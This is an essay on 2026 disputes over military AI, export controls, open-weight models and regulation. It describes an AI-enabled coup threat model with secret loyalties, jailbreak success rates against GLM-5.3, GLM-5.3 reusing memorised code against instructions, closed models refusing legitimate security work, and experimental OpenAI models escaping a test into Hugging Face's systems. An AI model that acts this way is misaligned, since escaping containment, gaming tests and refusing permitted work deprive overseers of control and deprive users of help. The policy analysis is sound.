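On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* lists eight suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. The Pentagon said the technology was for "lawful operational use", the standard Anthropic had rejected, and that having several suppliers would keep it from depending on one.

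Several of the eight publish open-weight models. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, Nvidia publishes Nemotron, and *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes Reflection as a start-up making open-source AI. An army that obtains weights under a permissive licence needs no promise from the developer about lawful use, because the developer has given up the right to object. The agreement can still help with installation and support.

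Open-weight models had reached the US military before the dispute. In 2024 Meta made an exception in Llama's licence for American defence work. In November 2025 WIRED reported that military contractors were trying out OpenAI's gpt-oss. One of them, EdgeRunner AI, had trained the model further on military documents to build an assistant that works without the cloud, and expected the Army and Air Force to begin testing the model. Another contractor, Lilt, translates and analyses foreign intelligence on computers with no internet connection. It found gpt-oss less suitable, partly because the model handles only text, and intelligence agencies also collect images and sound. These were early trials, but they show that open weights attract armed forces because a soldier can use the model without connecting to the developer, who will never know what the soldier asked.

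Cyber Command carries out the US military's operations on computer networks. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that he was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier or country. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* quotes him as wanting to be ready in case his operators prefer "an open-source made-in-China model". He did not say that the command was using a Chinese model, but if it did download one, Beijing could not withdraw it. Novotny also said that Cyber Command would never release a tool that acts without human supervision. That is a sensible rule, though with an open model only the command could enforce it.

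Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude. He said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. Michael had obvious reasons to call the change a success, but he also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported. The move had taken about seven months.

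Anthropic's refusal thus kept Claude from being used in the two ways the company objected to, but the Pentagon still had plenty of other AI. There is no public evidence that the military has used another company's model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Even if every closed developer had joined Anthropic in refusing, the Pentagon could have used an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. For anyone who hopes that companies will deny AI to armies, this is a real drawback of open release.

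### The hidden limits in Fable 5

While the lawsuits continued, Anthropic was preparing to sell the public a model with the abilities of Mythos. It released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and against distillation. If a request set off one of these safeguards, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Users were notified of the switch unless the request had set off the distillation safeguard, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

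Anthropic may have hoped that people copying its model would take longer to get around a safeguard they could not see. But the filter flagged requests that resembled distillation, and honest researchers also send models large numbers of systematic questions. A researcher comparing Fable with other models could have unknowingly published Opus's answers as Fable's. Critics accused Anthropic of holding back open-source research and misleading its customers. Anthropic apologised and made the distillation safeguard visible on 11 June.

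The episode lasted only two days, and nobody has shown that it spoiled any research. It makes Michael's worry about hidden changes more plausible, although Anthropic could not have done the same to a copy of Claude Gov on the Pentagon's computers. People who run an open-weight model themselves have the same protection. If they rent it from a hosting company, the company could secretly substitute a cheaper model, but a suspicious customer can compare the hosted model's answers with those of a downloaded copy.

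### The order of 12 June

The day after Anthropic's apology, Amazon warned senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order under the laws that control exports of sensitive technology. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic thought the order was so broad that it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans. It did so that night.

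The order gave no details of the danger, but officials told Anthropic they were acting because of the jailbreak. They feared that hostile users could reach the hacking abilities Fable shared with Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked those abilities in only one specific case. It also said it believed the same method would work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government had not restricted those models. Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent legal process.

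Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic again. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about security. Others blamed Anthropic, which had advertised Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually be believed. Both explanations could be partly true, because a government can act on a sincere fear more readily against a company it dislikes. That is a good reason to want the fixed procedure Anthropic asked for.

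In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) lists the promises Anthropic made as the relationship calmed, perhaps in return. The company would let federal authorities test its leading models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. After the June order, the government, previously a difficult customer, had early access to models that no other customer had seen.

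### What users abroad learned

For most people the interruption was a nuisance, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. But foreign customers had done nothing to cause the shutdown and had no way to contest it. The government's first exceptions were for organisations in the United States. A hospital in Britain or a bank in Japan had to wait for the US government's goodwill, and its own government could do little to help.

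The Stimson Center, a foreign policy research institute in Washington, concluded that countries relying on American AI could lose it whenever the US government chose, and might turn to Chinese models instead. It recommended supporting open models and spending more on fixing vulnerable software, because models as capable as Mythos would soon be widely available anyway. It cited the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models were six to nine months behind. By November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's June model on new tests of hacking, so the prediction was accurate.

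A downloaded model would have kept working after the order of 12 June, but a government can also act before a model is released. If American officials think a closed model is too dangerous for foreigners because one safeguard has a gap, they will object at least as much to published weights, whose safeguards anyone can remove. An American developer might then need permission to publish. Foreign users would keep the models they had downloaded, but might get no new ones from the United States.

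The Stimson Center also accepted that temporary restrictions may have been right for Mythos, since it was the first model of its kind. It objects to making restriction a permanent policy. This position is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides when temporary restrictions end.

The arrangement with the Pentagon suggests another way to protect customers. A developer could install copies of a closed model on the computers of a foreign ministry or hospital system and keep no means of switching them off. The customer would be safe from a sudden withdrawal, and the weights would stay off the internet unless someone stole them. However, the developer would still choose which customers received a copy, and export controls could block delivery.

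| | Fable 5 on Anthropic's service | Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer forbid a use? | Yes, and it can block requests | By contract, but it cannot see a breach | Only through the licence, if at all |
| Can the developer change the model unnoticed? | Yes | Not after delivery | No |
| Can the developer switch it off? | Yes | No | No |
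| Can the US government cut off a user abroad? | Yes, within hours | Not applicable | Not from a copy the user runs |
| Who can supply an improved version? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The developer, or anyone able to train it further |

Anthropic could both refuse the Pentagon and switch Fable off because nobody else could supply Claude. Publishing the weights would have made the shutdown impossible and the refusal pointless. Developers can protect selected customers from a shutdown by giving them permanent copies, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but they can no longer supervise how those copies are used.

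### Sole access and the danger of a coup

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a much worse abuse of control than anything that happened in 2026: a few people in a government or an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power. AI workers and soldiers could be openly loyal to one leader. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI abilities that make a coup easier, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

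Conspirators with sole access to a sufficiently capable AI could run many copies of it instead of recruiting experts who might betray them. The copies could look for weaknesses in military computer systems, plan the takeover and draft messages to win over wavering officials. Anyone trying to detect or resist the plot would have only weaker systems. If AI was also speeding up the conspirators' research, their advantage could grow quickly while outsiders knew little about it.

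For a few days in late June, the only customers with access to Mythos 5 were American organisations that the government had approved. This was nowhere near the situation Davidson and colleagues fear, because more than 100 organisations had the model and OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking abilities. But the government had restricted access this way in two weeks, with an export order and without a vote in Congress. If the model had been more capable and had no close competitor, the same steps could have produced something like sole access.

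The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses also bears on the risk of a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to assist with coups. A promise to stay within the law is a poor substitute for such training, because a president attempting a coup would say that his orders were lawful, and the courts might not rule in time. Lin took more than five months to reach a final judgment on Anthropic's claims, which was fast for a court but would be far too slow to stop a coup. The two uses that Anthropic refused are also among the most helpful to someone seizing power, since they reduce the need for police officers and soldiers who might disobey.

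This does not make Anthropic the right body to hold a veto. Its executives are unelected, and Davidson and colleagues worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. They recommend sharing the best systems among several parties, buying critical systems from several suppliers, setting rules against misuse, searching AI systems for secret loyalties, increasing outside oversight of leading developers, and establishing principles for governments' own use of AI. They do not propose general open release as the solution.

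The Pentagon started buying from several suppliers with its agreements in May, for its own reasons. If the head of one AI company had built a secret loyalty into a model, the military could now use other companies' models instead. But having eight suppliers does much less to restrain a president or defence secretary, because all eight accepted the standard that Anthropic rejected and have seen what happened to Anthropic.

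Open weights would help most against sole access, if the published model was close to the frontier and the people resisting a coup had enough computers to run it. They would also let outsiders search for secret loyalties, at least in the published version. But they could make it easier for a leader to build an army that is openly loyal to them. Davidson and colleagues rely on military AI refusing illegal orders, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to stop refusing. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least try to prevent this, if its government lets it.

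## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

In July 2026, US officials were discussing how to keep Americans from using Chinese open models, a month after the government had cut foreigners off from an American closed model. The immediate cause was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that momentum for a ban was growing again.

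### Plans for a ban

In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting DeepSeek and other Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and two security offices had considered advising companies against Chinese models. A proposed executive order would have let American companies host these models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Other officials, who feared stifling innovation, stopped all of these efforts. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan.

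None of these measures would have made it illegal to own a copy of Kimi. The Entity List limits what a company can buy from American suppliers, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains, so it would not directly affect someone who had already downloaded the weights. The order on hosting would have mattered more, because few businesses own computers large enough to run K3, and no hosting company could honestly guarantee the security of weights that nobody knows how to check fully.

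Senator Tom Cotton argued for restrictions in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. He was especially concerned about Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi, because defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software for the Pentagon. He also claimed that Chinese models write worse and less secure code for American users. If he is right, the Pentagon has a good reason to restrict what its contractors use. But this has little bearing on another of his examples, Airbnb's chatbot, which runs on Qwen.

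The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that Lutnick, the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff spent weeks debating options that included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off for the time being. No blanket ban was in force on 28 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, and in early August officials were still negotiating over access and government purchases.

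Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was also apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights.

### The July letter and Amodei's answer

On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft's copy lists more than 250 organisations. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post published by the company.

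| Issue | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry among developers, cloud companies and applications, and spread the gains | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Customer control | Customers can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid being tied to one supplier | Agrees |
| Single points of failure | Relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers, whose failures outsiders may not detect | Does not address this |
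| Distillation | It is a legitimate technique, and targeted rules should deal with unlawful uses | Agrees about targeted rules, but wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations |
| Irreversibility | Modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but this does not justify a prohibition | Agrees, and considers open weights potentially riskier than closed models for this reason |
| Testing | Openness allows rigorous evaluation, and protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms" | Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests before release |

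Amodei and the signatories agreed on more than the dispute suggested. Neither side wanted a ban, and Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because people who intend harm are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. The two sides agreed less about distillation. The signatories mainly feared that new rules would be too broad, while Amodei feared that Chinese developers would keep copying American models.

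The sharpest disagreement is about when a government may step in. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harm, but they admit that nobody can take weights back once they are released. A government that waits for an attack will act after the attackers have their copies. The signatories could reply that predictions of harm are often wrong, as OpenAI's were about GPT-2, and that officials allowed to act on predictions can block almost anything. Testing before release is a reasonable middle course, since it requires evidence of what a model can do without waiting for someone to be harmed.

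Amodei did not respond to the warning about single points of failure, although his own company had provided an example six weeks earlier, when one order from Washington led it to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. Tse and colleagues point out that open models can also fail widely, because a flaw in a shared base model spreads to every product built on it and the developer cannot make anyone install a repair. But users can repair their own copies or replace the model without anyone's permission.

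Amodei's main concern, ahead of misuse, was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He considered it irrelevant to this danger whether a model's weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. He proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

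This is a serious objection to relying on openness as a safeguard against armies, because publishing some models does not stop a state from building a better one privately. But Amodei's remedy would preserve an American lead, so it requires trust in the American companies and government that would hold it. Five months earlier, that government had threatened to compel his company to supply Claude without restrictions. The signatories do not resolve this problem either. They list the US military's use of open-source software among that software's successes and do not discuss how anyone might check what the military does with AI.

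### Who stood to gain

The signatories include EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; Palantir, which sells software to armed forces; and large investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who wants to run a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers for the same purpose. Investors benefit if the start-ups they own can use a free model instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

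OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, since cheap open-weight models compete with their best products. But signing did not commit them to anything, because the letter's requests are all addressed to policymakers. A company could sign it without ever publishing another model. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" but would not directly say that he opposed a ban.

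Anthropic had at least as much at stake, because it sells access to closed models and Chinese developers were offering something similar for much less. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. The measures he does support would also help Anthropic. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and a company of its size can afford compulsory tests more easily than a start-up can. He would exempt less capable models from testing, which would spare most small developers.

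Another criticism of both sides is that, under either programme, a handful of firms would still own most of the computers that run AI, and the public would have no say in what they build. Smith and colleagues argued about openness in general that a company can publish a model and still keep the data centres, the data and the customers. The letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which would help a little. Amodei would use tests to determine which models a company may release, but would leave the company as large as before. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). That argument is weaker if the main sponsors of openness also own the computers.

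### Whether open models favour attack or defence

The signatories argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses. Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, though each side may be right about a different kind of attack.

In computer security, a lot depends on who searches for flaws first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search by an AI model has a 30% chance of finding any given one. If defenders run ten searches and repair everything they find before attackers get the model, about three flaws remain (100 × 0.7^10 ≈ 2.8), and an attacker's first search will find less than one on average. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker's first search will find about 30. These numbers are invented. A real model would tend to miss the same flaws each time, but this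 would help the defenders, because an attacker using the same model would miss them too.

Anthropic gave some defenders a head start of this kind when it let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic could give them this lead only because it had kept the weights private, which weakens the signatories' argument. But Anthropic also chose who received the lead. A small hospital or a foreign water company would benefit if it used software that the chosen organisations had repaired, but it could not use the model to examine its own systems.

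Closed models can also refuse legitimate security work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused. A small security firm without special permission would probably have the same trouble. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, so both the firm and criminals could use it immediately.

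The signatories' argument therefore works best for software whose makers have had time to search it for flaws and whose users install fixes promptly. Defenders also need the staff and computers to run a large model. The argument works badly for old industrial equipment that nobody can update, since finding a flaw there helps only the attacker.

Biology may favour attackers more strongly. Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model would let people quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. The first vaccines reached the public within a year, but producing enough for everyone took much longer. An open-weight model might help scientists design a vaccine, but it would do much less to speed up clinical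 trials or build factories. One successful attacker could also cause a pandemic, whereas a criminal who breaks into a company's network usually harms only that company and its customers.

His argument depends on whether models enable people to do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' trial found at most a modest benefit from mid-2025 models, though newer ones give better advice. His argument also depends on how easily an attacker can buy the materials, and therefore on defences such as DNA screening.

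Tse and colleagues include such defences, which they call societal resilience, in their assessment of each release. In their view, whether a model is acceptable can depend on how well prepared a society is. This is sensible but hard to apply to open weights, which reach every country at once. For a pandemic virus, the countries with the weakest screening may matter most.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

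Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but let vetted security partners evaluate the model for two weeks before it published the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights. Wagner was not a disinterested observer, since Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, but the delay set a useful precedent.

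On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, published tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability and safeguards. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could use it too.

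Anthropic was testing a competitor that it had an interest in criticising, so the independent results are important. They support most of what it found about GLM-5.3:

- The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems.
- Irregular, an AI security firm, reported that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.
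- Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not entirely independent of the American companies. Its results also show that GLM-5.3 was not at the frontier, even though it nearly matched Mythos on one test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, slightly different assessment. In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, which tests that record only success would not detect.

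Anthropic's figures on safeguards show how easily an unskilled person could misuse GLM-5.3, but a skilled person could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, even if the safeguards had blocked every request. Z.ai had told Baptista and Chen that its protections included systems for screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, but these systems protect only Z.ai's own service. Better training against malicious requests might have delayed casual misuse, but it would not have made the release equivalent to Anthropic's closed service.

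These results all come from controlled tests and do not show that anyone used GLM-5.3 in a real attack. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. The release has not settled the argument between Huang, who wants more open American models, and Amodei. DeepLearning.AI wrote in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that the release had lent credibility to both sides. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had taken the danger seriously enough to wait, but it made the model available for anyone to download two weeks later.

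### Bans, tests, tiers and vetted access

A ban on Chinese models would do little about misuse, for the reason Amodei gave. It could reduce the risk of hidden faults in American software, but a rule for military and other critical systems would do that with fewer drawbacks. A ban would also concentrate power further by removing the cheapest alternatives to American suppliers. The US government could enforce it against American companies and perhaps those that depend on American technology, but Moonshot could keep publishing weights for everyone else.

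Testing before release has broader support. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the US allow any model onto its market, including Chinese open-weight models, if it passes tests for risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Such testing could reduce misuse considerably if the weights of models that failed stayed private. But whoever sets the pass mark would have great power. The order against Fable 5 showed how quickly an official can act on one reported weakness, and developers would need a way to appeal.

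The pass mark also makes it difficult to treat open and closed models equally. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability, because a closed developer can still monitor its users and block requests. Two equally capable models could then get the same test result, but only the closed one would be legal to release. That may be right for models that could help start a pandemic, but it would leave the most capable models to closed developers. Advocates of openness therefore have reason to ask how any testing law would set its thresholds before they support it.

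Foreign developers could ignore such a law if they did not need the American market. A government could forbid local companies to host an untested model, but it could not stop developers from publishing the model abroad, where a single download site would be enough to distribute it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would suffer from a pandemic too. His argument is plausible for pandemics but less so for hacking, where each government may want better tools than the other has.

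Some researchers would replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can control its risks. A weak model could be released freely, while a stronger one might go to auditors first and to the public later or not at all. The paper also notes that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

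Tiers would limit misuse with less damage to ordinary users than a ban, because most businesses do not need the most capable model. People could still leave a supplier, but the most capable models would not be widely held, since the public would have only models well below the frontier. Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for those well below it. If regulators used only that comparison, a model could qualify for lighter checks just because closed models had improved, even though it was no less dangerous. The framework also has fixed red lines, which would prevent this if enforced.

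Access for vetted users can be one of these tiers or a separate policy. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai limited access to vetted partners for two weeks. Tse and colleagues also suggest controlled downloads, in which approved users receive the weights. A hospital could then keep a copy that no developer could switch off. But Meta's first Llama leaked within about a week of going to approved researchers, so controlled downloads are safer with fewer recipients. The developer or government that approves users also decides who has power, and it could refuse critics as well as criminals. No country can impose vetting on a foreign laboratory that prefers to publish its weights.

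### The rules as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act already treats open models differently. It applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer who publishes a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare some of the documents that other developers must give regulators and customers, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to Tse and colleagues. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues observe that it emphasises safeguards before release, because developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards.

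The exemption eases the requirements for small open developers without, at least in principle, excusing the most dangerous models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights used for each fragment of text and by the number of fragments in the training data. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights at a time and trained on about 15.5 trillion fragments, so it needed roughly 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^24 operations. It was one of the best open-weight models of 2025, yet its training took less than a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities, and it will probably need to as training becomes more efficient.

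The Act also covers people who modify a model, if they significantly change its abilities or risks. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest asking whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, and someone planning a crime would be unlikely to register with the Commission in any case.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal would end a hosted service but not affect downloaded copies. A foreign developer might also decide that Europe is not worth the trouble, as Meta did when it denied European companies the rights to some versions of Llama.

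The United States has no comparable federal law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter for open release:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
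- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Approval before release suits open weights better than a power to act later, because the regulator's only real chance to prevent misuse comes before release. But it also gives the executive branch a veto over which American models the public may own. Even without a veto, liability could discourage open release, because a developer might be liable for a copy that a stranger had altered and that the developer could neither see nor stop. Congress could avoid this by limiting the developer's liability to faults in the original weights, though lawyers might struggle to separate those from faults that arose in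 fine-tuning.

These bills could block releases by American developers but not by Chinese ones. The November framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai is therefore more interesting than most voluntary guidelines, because a leading Chinese developer helped write it. It applies only to open-weight models near the frontier and sorts them into three zones. A developer may publish a "green" model in full if the risk would remain acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A "yellow" model needs restricted or gradual release, and a developer should suspend the release of a "red" one.

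Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a carefully staged release, since vetted partners tested it before Z.ai published the weights. But staging protects only temporarily, and their framework's test for full release is whether an altered copy would be acceptable. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos at developing attacks, and Anthropic had considered its first Mythos model too dangerous for general release. Z.ai may have judged that the benefit to defenders outweighed this risk. The framework allows for such a judgement, and Tse and colleagues note that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

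That flexibility is the framework's main weakness as a safeguard, since Z.ai chooses the zone for its own models and nobody can overrule the choice. The framework also leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm. It relies partly on the websites that distribute weights, which could check who downloads a model and remove dangerous versions. This would catch some careless users, but it would also let a few websites, such as Hugging Face, control access to open models.

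The Chinese government could turn such guidelines into law and bind Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek as no American or European regulator can. If it and the US government did this together, they could probably keep most dangerous weights off the internet. They would also decide which models everyone else could have, while their own armed forces kept access to the rest.

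## Apertus, OLMo and INTELLECT: open models built outside the large companies

Companies published most of the open-weight models in the disputes of 2026, and a company can stop publishing if its plans change or its government tells it to. People who want a dependable supply of new models need someone else to build them. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and Myers West, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2024) argued that hardly anyone else can. It identified a handful of fully open AI systems, but found that only a few large technology companies could build and run large systems from start to finish.

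Widder and colleagues took no position on whether openness is good. They considered thorough openness necessary for a democratic AI industry but far from sufficient. They also noted that the companies open models were supposed to challenge were among the loudest in calling for those models to be exempt from regulation.

### What an open model still depends on

Chips are the hardest dependence to escape. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, so developers outside the big companies still have to buy or rent them. The US government can also decide which countries get these chips, and in 2022 it restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China.

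Training also requires a data centre that connects thousands of chips closely enough for them to work as one computer. Few universities or charities own one, and Widder and colleagues observed that even non-corporate developers usually lease theirs from large technology companies. Anyone who wants to offer the finished model to millions of people has to lease more computing capacity.

The software tools are a subtler problem because many of them are free. Google built TensorFlow and Facebook built PyTorch, two libraries for making neural networks. Both remain open source, according to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, so nobody can take them away. But a company whose tools become the standard, as Meta hoped Llama would, can still steer how everyone else works. CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's chips, restricts developers more because it is made only for Nvidia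 hardware.

Finally, a developer has to reach customers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of hosted language models. Openness alone may not change this. Slater and Masiello's *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* (2023) gives the example of Android, whose code is open. Google still has significant control over Android's development, and the market for phone software remains concentrated.

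Slater and Masiello, two policy consultants, nevertheless thought that open alternatives limit what dominant firms can do. Many customers need only a model that is good enough and can use a free one. The low prices of some Chinese open-weight models support this view.

Being able to switch models can also matter in an emergency. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the World Economic Forum article, whose author works for the open-model company Reflection, leading closed models refused to analyse records of the attack because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

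Open models have these benefits, but they free a customer only from the model's supplier. A business that moves from GPT-5.2 to Qwen probably still uses Nvidia chips in somebody else's data centre. Free models may strengthen the companies that own the hardware, because customers who save money on the model can spend more on computing.

### Apertus

Switzerland tried to avoid several of these dependencies at once. In September 2025 its federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the model Apertus (Latin for "open"). It is the main product of a wider programme. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* lists the programme's support as 20 million Swiss francs from the federal research institutions, donations and industry partnerships, and more than 10 million chip-hours of computing.

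Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the larger one on 15 trillion fragments of text from 1,811 languages. They used only openly available text and left out websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even if the text had been collected before the request. They published the weights, intermediate versions, training code and scripts for reconstructing the data.

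Slater and Masiello complained that people who fine-tune Llama are stuck with the choices Meta made in the original training. Users of Apertus can change the choices made in its original training and retrain the model, if they have enough chips.

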